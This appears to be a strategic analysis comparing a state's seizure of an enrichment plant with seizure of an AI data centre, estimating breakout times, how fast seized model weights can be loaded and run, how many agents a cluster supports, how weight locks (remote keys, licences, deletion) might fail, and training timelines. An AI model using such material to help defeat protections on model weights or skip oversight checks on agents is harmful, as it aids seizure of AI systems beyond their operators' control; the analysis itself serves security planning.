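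The agreement later collapsed, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium in June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Even a plant with a tenth of the capacity in the worked example would have needed about 23 days to enrich enough of it for a first bomb.

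Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Iran declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

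A second war began on 28 February 2026. UN nuclear inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September but have had no access to Iran's other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the UN nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

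Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate its breakout time with much confidence. The experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought in August that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. The Hebrew version, *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), quotes a warning that Iran could make one in less than a year. Enrichment might take only days or weeks, so most of that year would presumably be spent reaching the uranium, getting centrifuges to run and building the weapon. After two bombing campaigns, the estimate for one bomb is about as long as Baruch's was in 1946, and the uranium stock is the main reason it isn't longer.

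### From one bomb to ten

A stock also changes how quickly later bombs follow the first. If a state seized the 10,000-unit plant together with 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, it could enrich material for nine bombs in about 20 days. The tails from those nine batches would be 187 kg of uranium at 20 per cent, enough for a tenth bomb after another ten days. Once the plant had used up the little enriched feed that remained, it would need 196 days for each further bomb. After a year the state would have material for about twelve bombs. Without the captured stock, it would have enough for one and most of a second.

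This is why the consultants insisted on small stocks, and why the size of a seized stockpile could matter more than anything else about the plant. If a rival took over an identical plant a month later, but with no stockpile, it would have material for about one bomb when the first state had enough for eleven or twelve.

A state with enough material for ten bombs must still turn it into weapons it can deliver. Albright reports that Iraq's nearly finished design was about 120 cm across, too wide for the country's Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead no wider than 70 to 80 cm. Iraq planned a larger missile, but it would not have been ready until 1993. A Western official quoted by Bloomberg estimated in November 2026 that Iran had at least 1,700 missiles left and was making 50 a month, but Iran would still need a warhead small and sturdy enough for one of them. A state could drop a cruder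 bomb from an aircraft, as the United States did in 1945, but a well-defended country might stop the aircraft before it arrived.

Even ten usable weapons would not let a state impose its will on a rival with hundreds or thousands of warheads, though they would make the state much harder to attack. To get anywhere near that number, the state would have to keep the plant running for years or have seized a very large one.

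## How fast a cluster that holds trained weights could be put to use

A government that seized a data centre holding an unlocked frontier model could have the model working for it within hours, if the machines stayed on and a few of the staff cooperated. If the staff fled or damaged equipment, it might need weeks or months. Encryption could prevent the government from using the model at all if the key were abroad, but as of 2026 nobody has shown that encryption would hold against a government that physically has the machines.

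### From the gate to a running model

The state must complete six steps before it can use a model. There is no public record of a government seizing a large AI cluster and putting it to use, so the times below for people, buildings and power are rough judgments. The times for weights and software are better supported, because companies load and run very large models every day.

| Step | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
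| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical control | Hours | Days |
| Administrator access | Minutes | Days to weeks |
| Usable weights | Minutes | Never, without the key |
| Serving software | Minutes | Weeks |
| Power and cooling | No interruption | Months |
| Competent staff | Already there | Weeks to months |

A data centre's security staff are there to stop thieves, so soldiers should control the buildings within hours.

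Next the government needs administrator access, meaning the accounts used to control the machines. A willing administrator can log in within minutes. If the administrators have all left, or colleagues abroad have cancelled their accounts, the state's own engineers would have to take over the management systems, which would probably take days to weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers, though it reports that no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Such attackers would often work remotely, whereas a government that has seized the building has physical access to the machines and possibly to the people who run them.

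Whether a seized cluster holds trained weights depends on what it is used for. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, explains that companies tend to train models on purpose-built clusters that they control tightly, but serve customers from many places, including rented chips and shared data centres. The same weights stay in use for millions of requests, so a site that serves customers normally has a complete model loaded and running when it is seized.

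*CloakLM* also warns that a competitor who took the weights could serve the model at negligible marginal cost, though this assumes the competitor has the chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on how countries could keep using AI if foreign suppliers cut them off, says a country needs both the weights and the capacity to serve them. A government that seizes a cluster holding the weights gets both at once, whereas a thief who copies the weights still has to find that capacity.

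On a working site, the serving software, which spreads the weights over many chips and sends them requests, is already installed and tuned. Power is usually on too, and the host state can generally give orders to the grid operator that supplies the site. A B200, a recent Nvidia chip, needs about 2.17 kW including cooling and other overheads, so 200,000 of them would need about 434 MW. Restarting a site of that size after a shutdown might take days, and replacing a wrecked transformer or cooling plant could take months.

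A state would need only a few dozen people to keep a model running on a site that already works. It could train them beforehand on openly available models, which run on much of the same software. This resembles the secret preparation that worried Baruch, and it would be hard to detect because thousands of ordinary companies also train staff on these models.

### Moving the weights

A trained model is expensive to produce, but its file is small enough to transfer quickly. If the model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes one byte, the file is 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second would transfer it in 80 seconds, and an office connection of one gigabit a second would take about two and a quarter hours.

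Storage can be slower than the network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives illustrative load times for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Loading it from cloud storage at 2.5 gigabytes a second takes over five minutes. If eight copies load from the same store at once, they share its bandwidth and each takes about 43 minutes. If the weights are already in the servers' main memory, loading them onto the chips takes about five seconds.

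DeepSeek spreads each copy of its model that writes output over 144 chips. At that ratio, a cluster of 200,000 chips would need about 1,400 copies. Loading each one separately from that single slow store would take more than four days. A competent engineer would instead have each group of machines pass the model on as soon as it had received it. The number of copies would then double every round, so eleven rounds would be enough for 2,048 copies. At 80 seconds a round, a 1 TB model would fill the cluster in about 15 minutes.

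Fast storage makes even that unnecessary. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the company's file system can read 6.6 tebibytes a second across 180 machines. At that rate it could supply all 1,400 copies of R1 in about two minutes.

A seizure is hard to undo because, once the seizing state has access to the weights, it can send a copy to another cluster on its territory in minutes. Even if other states then retook or destroyed the seized site, it could still run the model, though on fewer chips. Unless the weights are locked, other states would have to act within hours to keep the model out of its hands.

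### How quickly outsiders have run released models

Some companies publish the weights of large models, so we can see how fast people outside the developer get a new model working. DeepSeek published V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured how it ran on different chips over the following six weeks. On Nvidia chips, two widely used open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, supported it from release, and most of the published set-ups worked without major problems.

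Other combinations went much worse. On AMD's MI355X chips, the model at first gave each user one or two *tokens* a second. A token is a short piece of text, usually a bit less than a word, so this was slower than people read. Shan and colleagues called it unusable. AMD's engineers had made the model more than 100 times faster by day 26.

Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a fault that was harder to see. Its code fixed one of the model's internal dimensions at 4,096, but V4 Pro needs 7,168, and Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that would have stopped the program. The model didn't crash immediately, but it produced invalid text. Nobody noticed the problem for a week, and it took a few more days to get the repair approved. A government team working alone on a model it did not build could lose a week in the same way or, worse, act on the bad output.

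Running a model efficiently takes longer than getting it to run. Shan and colleagues mention thousands of hours of engineering work on V4. On B200 chips, better software alone raised output from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt on the first day to nearly 500,000 in early June. Outsiders were slower with R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. In May, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described what its developers believed was the first open-source system to nearly match DeepSeek's own throughput at large scale.

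Still, a state that got 60 per cent of the possible output on the first day would have little reason to wait for the rest.

These examples make the seizing state's task look easier than it would be, because DeepSeek wanted people to run its models. It published the weights in a form that outsiders could use, and support on the day of release suggests that the software teams had time to prepare. Engineers at rival companies then shared their fixes. When SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Shan works, had a breakdown in its newest Nvidia cluster, the cloud company CoreWeave found it two spare racks. A government that had just seized a data centre could not expect such help. If it had only the weights of a closed model, its engineers would have to work out the design and write the serving software themselves, which might take weeks.

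But a model on a captured cluster may also be easier to start than a newly released one, because the cluster was probably running it just before the capture, with the right software and settings for its chips. First-day deployment is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly a site captured in working order could be used, but it is much too optimistic if the operators erased the software as they left.

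### How many agents could run

The number of *agents*, meaning instances of the model that each work on their own task, is a better measure of how much work the cluster can do than the number of copies in memory. This is because one loaded copy can handle thousands of separate conversations at once.

DeepSeek's account of its own serving system in 2025 gives a starting point. A node, which is a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips, wrote 14,800 output tokens a second, as The Decoder reported, and the paper on Huawei's system gives the same rate as 1,850 per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a cloud vendor's page that reproduces DeepSeek's description. For a seized cluster of 200,000 such chips, the sum is:

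1. 200,000 / 8 = 25,000 nodes.
2. 25,000 × 14,800 = 370 million tokens a second.
3. 370 million / 21 = about 17.6 million agents.

This estimate is too high, because it assumes that every node writes output. Some nodes have to read the input first, which includes instructions, documents and earlier parts of the conversation. DeepSeek's totals for a whole day cover both kinds of work. An average of 226.75 nodes read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, or about 8,600 output tokens a second per node. That cuts the estimate to about 10 million agents. The number could be lower still for other workloads, which might not let the cluster reuse earlier computation as DeepSeek did for 56 per cent of its input.

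Less polished software would cut the number of agents much further. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists rates of only 378 to 1,300 tokens a second for R1 spread over ten H100 chips. The number also falls steeply if each agent has to work faster, because a chip gets most of its output by handling many requests together, and larger batches slow down each request. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a chip's peak rate is 1,376 tokens a second, but it produces only 74.2 when each user must receive 50 tokens a second. The newer B200 produces 4,610 tokens a second at the same speed per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200*.

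| Basis for the estimate | Tokens a second per agent | Agents on 200,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, H800, output only | 21 | 17.6 million |
| DeepSeek, H800, whole system over a day | 21 | 10 million |
| Simpler serving, H100 | 21 | 360,000–1.2 million |
| SemiAnalysis, H100 | 50 | 33,000–300,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, B200 | 50 | 2–18 million |

The last two rows have wide ranges because SemiAnalysis apparently counts input tokens in its rates. In its test, eight of every nine tokens are input, so the lower figures count only a ninth of the total as output.

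All five rows are for R1, which takes unusually little compute to run for its size because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If a model used ten times as many parameters per token, the same cluster could run very roughly a tenth as many agents. Long tasks would lower the number further because they require more context, the text the model uses as it writes. DeepSeek's average context was 4,989 tokens. An agent that has been working on a large piece of software for hours may need many times that, and the extra text takes up memory that could have served other agents.

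Newer chips and software raise these rates. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* gives a maximum of over 30,000 tokens a second for eight Blackwell chips, twice DeepSeek's rate. vLLM sustains 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip, or 17,600 per eight-chip node. As a check, the larger V4 Pro runs at nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. At that rate, a site with 200,000 B200 chips could run about 4.3 million agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, if all the tokens counted are output, or about 480,000 agents if eight-ninths are input.

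So the range runs from tens of thousands to more than ten million. For a current frontier model on recent chips, hundreds of thousands to a few million seems a reasonable guess.

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The lowest estimate in the table matches that, and the 10 million from DeepSeek's figures is more than 300 times as many. But Anthropic's number leaves out customers' requests, which take up many of its chips, so it isn't the most the company could run.

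It may, however, indicate how many agents an organisation can use well. Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At the same rate, 10 million agents would produce about 17,000 cases a week. A state could skip the checks, but millions of agents might then make mistakes that nobody catches. It would also have to find useful work for the agents, and planning that work could easily take longer than starting the model. Even then, the work might not be enough to overcome a nuclear-armed rival.

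Fast start-up also helps the seizing state's rivals. If other governments have the same model and similar clusters on their own soil, they could put them to military use within hours. The seizing state's head start would then be little more than the time its rivals take to decide to do so. If they lack the model, they would have to obtain it or train one, and the head start could be much longer.

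### Locks on the weights

How long encryption delays a state that seizes trained weights depends on who holds the key and how well the hardware protects it. If the weights are properly encrypted, the state cannot recover them without the key, however many computers it adds, but once it gets the key it can have them in minutes. Engineers can calculate how long a given plant needs to purify denatured uranium, but they can't calculate the delay for encrypted weights in the same way.

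Encrypted weights are hard to protect during use because a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. *Confidential computing* decrypts them inside a protected part of the chip, where even the site's administrators cannot read them. This protects against copying, but it would not by itself stop a government from using a model that is already running on machines it holds. The government may only need to send the model requests and read the answers. A lock meant for seizures therefore also has to stop the model from running.

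One way to limit a state's use of a seized model is to keep the key abroad, on a server that releases it when the machines start the model and refuses after a seizure. If the machines need permission only when they start, a model that is already running will keep running until the next restart. Hardware-bound licences would prevent this, because each chip would run the model only while it held a valid permit. If permits lasted a day and were not renewed after the seizure, the state could use the model for at most a day.

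Short permits are risky in peacetime, because a fault at the licensing office would halt every cluster that depends on it. Operators would therefore want permits that last for weeks, but then a state that seized a cluster could keep using it for weeks.

Several governments could also share control of a key. Well-established methods can divide a key into, say, five parts so that any three can restore it and any two reveal nothing. This resembles General Cabell's idea of sharing out the components of the bomb, except that the parts of a key can be sent across the world in a second.

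Partners could split the model instead of the key, with half of its layers in one country and half in another. Neither half would be much use alone. But the computation for each token would have to cross the border and return before the next token could begin. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, each agent is limited to roughly 20 tokens a second, about what DeepSeek's users received in 2025. A longer distance would slow each agent further, although the cluster could work on other agents' requests during the wait.

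The least disruptive defence is to delete the weights on the site. The owner loses little if it has copies elsewhere, and it can restore them in minutes after a false alarm. The operators of an enrichment plant have no equivalent, since they cannot make a stock of enriched uranium disappear. Deletion works only if the order takes effect before the state controls the machines and the state has not already secretly copied the weights.

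Most of these locks are still immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and control what the chip may do, inside a case that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they expect most of the mechanisms they studied to need years of research, and warn that the protected areas in existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

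In the summer of 2026, the basic work of protecting weights was still listed as work to be done. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most. Using confidential computing to protect weights and other key components ranked fourth, and designing and building a tamper-proof module to hold weights ranked eighth. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security, but the ranking came from the experts they consulted. *CloakLM*, published that June, is a research proposal for protecting weights while a model is serving customers.

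There appears to be no public test of how long any of these locks would delay a government that has the machines, skilled engineers and no fear of prosecution. The locks might deny it the model permanently if the operator keeps the keys abroad and issues short permits, or delay it by only an afternoon if the operator leaves a usable key on the site. Planners who need a guaranteed delay, as those of 1946 did, could not safely count on more than a few days from the locks available now. A state that fails to open the lock can still use the chips to train its own model.

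## How long it would take to train a frontier model on a seized cluster without weights

A state that seized 200,000 AI chips but no usable model could probably train a frontier model in about four months if it had its data and staff ready, or in about a year if it did not. It might need only a month if it started from a published model that was already close to the frontier, though its rivals could download the same model.

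### The arithmetic of a training run

The length of a training run is roughly

time = *C* / (*N* × *R* × *u*)

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, *N* is the number of chips, *R* is the most operations one chip can do in a second, and *u* is the fraction of that speed that goes into useful training.

The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that the seized cluster has 200,000 chips, that each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an Nvidia H100), and that 40 per cent of this is useful:

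1. The cluster does 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
2. The run takes (5 × 10²⁶) / (8 × 10¹⁹) = 6.25 million seconds.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 72 days.

Half as many chips would take twice as long, about 145 days. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and would take about 21 days.

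The number of operations is the least certain part of this calculation. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 "speculative", and developers rarely publish theirs, so newer models may have used much more. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. But Epoch AI estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a state that only wanted to match Grok 4 a year later would need about a third of the operations.

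| Goal | Operations | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 700,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match Grok 4 with methods a year newer | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48 days | 24 days | 7 days |
| Repeat Grok 4's run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 72 days | 21 days |
| Match the largest run a year later, on trend | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 723 days | 362 days | 103 days |

Even this range may be too narrow, because some developers get much more from each operation than others. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, Grok 4 scores 147. GPT-5 scores 150, with about an eighth of Grok 4's training operations by Epoch's (also speculative) estimate. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scores 148 with about 1/86 of Grok 4's operations. The margins of error overlap, so Kimi may not be better than Grok 4. The example cluster would need only about 20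 hours to do as many operations as Kimi's training took, so a state with Moonshot's data and methods would have little need for a 72-day run if it only wanted to match Grok 4.

### How long recent runs have taken

Epoch AI lists the training times of many models. The newest detailed account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the American company Reflection trained its first model.

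| Model | Released | Operations | Main run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| Beam | 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 22 days |

(The operations for Beam follow from Reflection's rule of six per token for each parameter in use.)

Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as many operations as training GPT-4 but slightly less time, because xAI used far more computing power. So three months is probably how long developers are willing to wait, not a technical minimum. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. A state with one seized cluster has less choice, because it may not be able to get more chips.

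These runs also suggest that it is a little optimistic to assume the chips spend 40 per cent of their capacity on useful work. Llama 3.1 trained for 89 days on about 16,000 H100s, which implies about 30 per cent. At that rate, the example run would take 96 days.

Beam did worse on this measure. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a paper on choosing model designs, splits the useful fraction into two parts: the share of peak speed that the chips reach during training, and the share of time spent on progress that the developer keeps. For Beam these were 18 per cent and 77 per cent, which multiply to about 14 per cent. But Reflection used GB300s, which have more than twice the peak speed of an H100. If a state seized 200,000 GB300s and used them as efficiently as Reflection did, the example run would take about 101 days.

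A better team could train the model faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each GB300 with open-source training software. The run would take 23 days if 200,000 chips could sustain that speed, but the test used only 256.

### Keeping the cluster running

In a normal training run, the chips constantly exchange results, so one failure can stop them all. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

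Reflection had to restart Beam's main run, which used 6,144 chips, 103 times in 22 days. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips took longer to get back to full speed, and the run lost about an hour per restart in all. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 200,000 would fail about every nine minutes, roughly the time Reflection needed to resume training. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that connects chips, cites a similar estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would probably fail within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

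A state therefore couldn't run 200,000 chips the way Reflection ran 6,144. It would need software that keeps the working chips training when others fail. The cluster's previous operators may well have had such software, but they could erase it as they left. The state could instead train on a quarter of the chips, but that would take 289 days rather than 72.

Staff who know the cluster make a big difference to how much training time is lost. Near the end of Beam's run, Reflection's engineers relaunched it with the fixes collected so far, and the share of time that went into lasting progress rose from 73 to 92 per cent. ByteDance kept training productively for 97 per cent of the time over three months on 9,600 chips, despite more than 38,000 recorded failures. A new team might eventually reach similar rates, but it would lose time learning which machines and cables cause trouble.

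A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without stopping the run or giving a warning, and the errors then spread into the model. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults. A government that had just driven out the previous staff would also have to consider whether a strange result came from a bad chip or from sabotage.

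### Data, methods and reinforcement learning

The formula leaves out the work before and after the main run. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages, removed exact duplicates to leave 97 billion documents, then filtered those and added other sources. The result was 13.7 trillion unique tokens, some of which it used more than once. A team starting from nothing would probably need months to do this. However, a state could collect and clean its data on ordinary computers before the seizure, without alerting anyone. It might also find the operator's training data on the site.

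A state can learn a lot about methods from published reports. Reflection lists the settings for its main run in detail, and much of the necessary software is free. But the leading developers keep their best methods secret, and finding methods better than the published ones takes experiments. Reflection tested each proposed change on a series of smaller models before using it at full size. Developers typically do the research computing for a model several months before they release it, according to Epoch AI. A state that copied a published method could skip most of those months, but would get a model much like the published one.

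Even with a good recipe, a training run can fail. For example, the model's error may suddenly jump, and engineers may have to return to an earlier saved copy or start again. A failure halfway through the example run could waste more than a month, but a careful team might lose no time this way. The American company Arcee reports in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens without any such jumps.

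After the main run, developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks such as fixing software, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For Beam this took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, more than twice the chip time of the main run. The model made over 100 million attempts, which occupied most of the chips, and Reflection ran the tasks themselves on more than 20 other clusters in four regions. A state that had seized a single site would have to prepare the tasks and find ordinary computers to run them.

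Extra chips help less at this stage, because the model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them, and a long software task may take hours. It would be risky to assume that 200,000 chips could do Reflection's four weeks of work in a day and a half, as simple division suggests. (If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning, some of this time is already in the 72 days.)

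### Starting from an open-weight model

A state could skip the main training run by downloading an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights. It could have the model running on the seized chips within hours if the site was in working order, and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. The lag varies by skill, and was about seven months on a furniture assembly test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so open-weight models are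 probably further behind the best model in existence.

On the day of the seizure, then, the state could have a model about as good as the best public one of four months earlier. This lag is the time open developers took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. Closed developers keep improving their models in the meantime, so the state would not necessarily catch up in another four months.

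Far more computing power might shorten the lag. Many open models of 2025 took only about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) places DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in that range. The example cluster could do around 100 times as many operations in 72 days. If open developers trail mainly because they lack chips, a state with 200,000 of them could close the gap quickly.

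Kimi K2.5 reached Grok 4's level with a tiny fraction of the training operations, which suggests that data and methods matter at least as much as computing power. Some open developers may also have trained on the answers of stronger closed models. A state that had just seized a data centre would probably lose access to those models, and more chips would not make up for the missing data and methods.

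Reinforcement learning is probably the best use for the extra chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam kept improving as Reflection added computing power at this stage, with no sign of levelling off. In the same four weeks, 200,000 chips would provide 19 times as much chip time. But a large run does not guarantee a leading model. Reflection believes its run was one of the largest of its kind by an open developer, yet Beam solved only 43 per cent of the tasks in one software test, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 74 per cent.

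Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, including the state's rivals. Seizing the cluster gives the state more computing power to improve the model and run more copies of it.

### Seizing compared with building

A state could also build a large cluster instead of seizing one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch's figures for construction time, which are about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. The twelve-month figure is close to the eleven months that Hanford's B Reactor took to build.

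These are the best cases, and Finke assumes the state already has its chips. A builder without chips or enough electricity would need longer. A seizure therefore saves at least four months and perhaps more than a year, but it does not shorten the training that follows. If a prepared state needs four months to train a model on a seized cluster, it would need about eight if it had to build a cluster first, even at record speed.

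If rivals with no large data centre started building one on the day of the seizure and matched the record construction time, their site would open at about the time the seizing state finished training.

### A low and a high estimate

The times for preparation, failed runs and testing in the table below are rough judgments. The times for the main runs come from the formula, for 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 200,000 chips.

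| | Open-weight model, well prepared | From scratch, well prepared | From scratch, badly prepared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the site, data and software | Days | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Main run | None | 72 days | 101 days |
| Time lost to failed runs | None | None | 1 month |
| Reinforcement learning and testing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| Total | About 1 month | About 4 months | About 1 year |

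The low estimate of about a month depends most on whether four weeks of reinforcement learning can bring the open-weight model to the frontier. If they can't, the state has to do its own main training run, and the total rises to about four months.

The high estimate is about a year and depends most on the size of the main run. If a frontier model now takes five times as many operations to train as Grok 4 did, the main run alone would last about 500 days and the whole effort more than two years. A government in a hurry would probably settle for a smaller model.

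The high estimate is twelve months, the same as Baruch's figure for a first bomb. But rivals are better placed during this year than they would have been in 1946, because some already have frontier models, which they can keep using and improving while the seizing state trains its first.

They would also have more time to attack the site or cut off its power. Unlike a state that has captured a trained model, a state in the middle of a main run still depends on the seized cluster. It could quickly copy its partly trained model, since a full saved copy of Beam's main run was only 7.7 TB, but it could not finish the run without another large cluster. An attack or power cut in the second month could therefore still stop it from completing the model.

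## How fast AI-driven research could widen the seizing state's lead

A state that starts up a captured model has only the capability that the model's developer had the day before, and several rivals may have equally capable models. To gain a decisive advantage, the state would probably need a better model than theirs, and it might try to build one by using the captured model for AI research. Rough measurements suggest that one isolated cluster would need about four years to make the progress that Anthropic recently made in well under two. At that pace, rivals who kept their chips and researchers would overtake it. But nobody can yet rule out that AI speeds up research several times more than these measurements suggest, in which case the state could make the same progress in months.

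### The loop and its condition

Better models can do more research, which yields better methods and, in turn, better models. This loop is slowed because improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Many people call the loop *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about how strong it must be to qualify. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise term, self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. This is a good test for a seizure, because a state with one captured cluster can't count on getting more people or chips.

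Their condition for it is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where

- *r* is the return to research, meaning how many doublings of efficiency researchers get from each doubling of research effort. A method is twice as efficient if it trains an equally good model with half the computation.
- *e* is the proportional rise in research effort when the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Effort here includes people, AI researchers and the chips that run experiments.
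- *c* is the number of points a model gains when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one, which is a 2.7-fold improvement.

In words, a gain in efficiency must produce enough extra research effort for the next gain of the same size to arrive sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental chips have also roughly tripled. They put *c* at 6.5, based on how models' scores rise with training computation. To pass the threshold, *e* must therefore be more than 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

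### Measurements so far

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 / 16 = 0.087, so each point corresponds to a productivity increase of about 9 per cent. That gives the loop a strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the required strength.

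Following one turn of the loop shows what this means in practice:

1. Researchers double the efficiency of their methods, and the next model gains 6.5 × ln 2 = 4.5 points.
2. At 0.087 a point, the better model raises research effort by 48 per cent.
3. Because *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice the effort to arrive as quickly. With only 1.48 times the effort, it takes 2 / 1.48 = 1.35 times as long.

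Progress continues, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before.

These inputs could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers in a 2026 survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, *r* would be ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1.

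| Staff productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With both of the higher figures, the loop would already sustain itself. But this estimate of *r* is probably too high, because research inputs have also grown much faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

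An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the value of a point has risen recently. If productivity had doubled over the last five points, each of those would have been worth 14 per cent, almost the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other signs suggest that AI is doing more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading a quarter of the work of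 building the company's next models, CNA reported.

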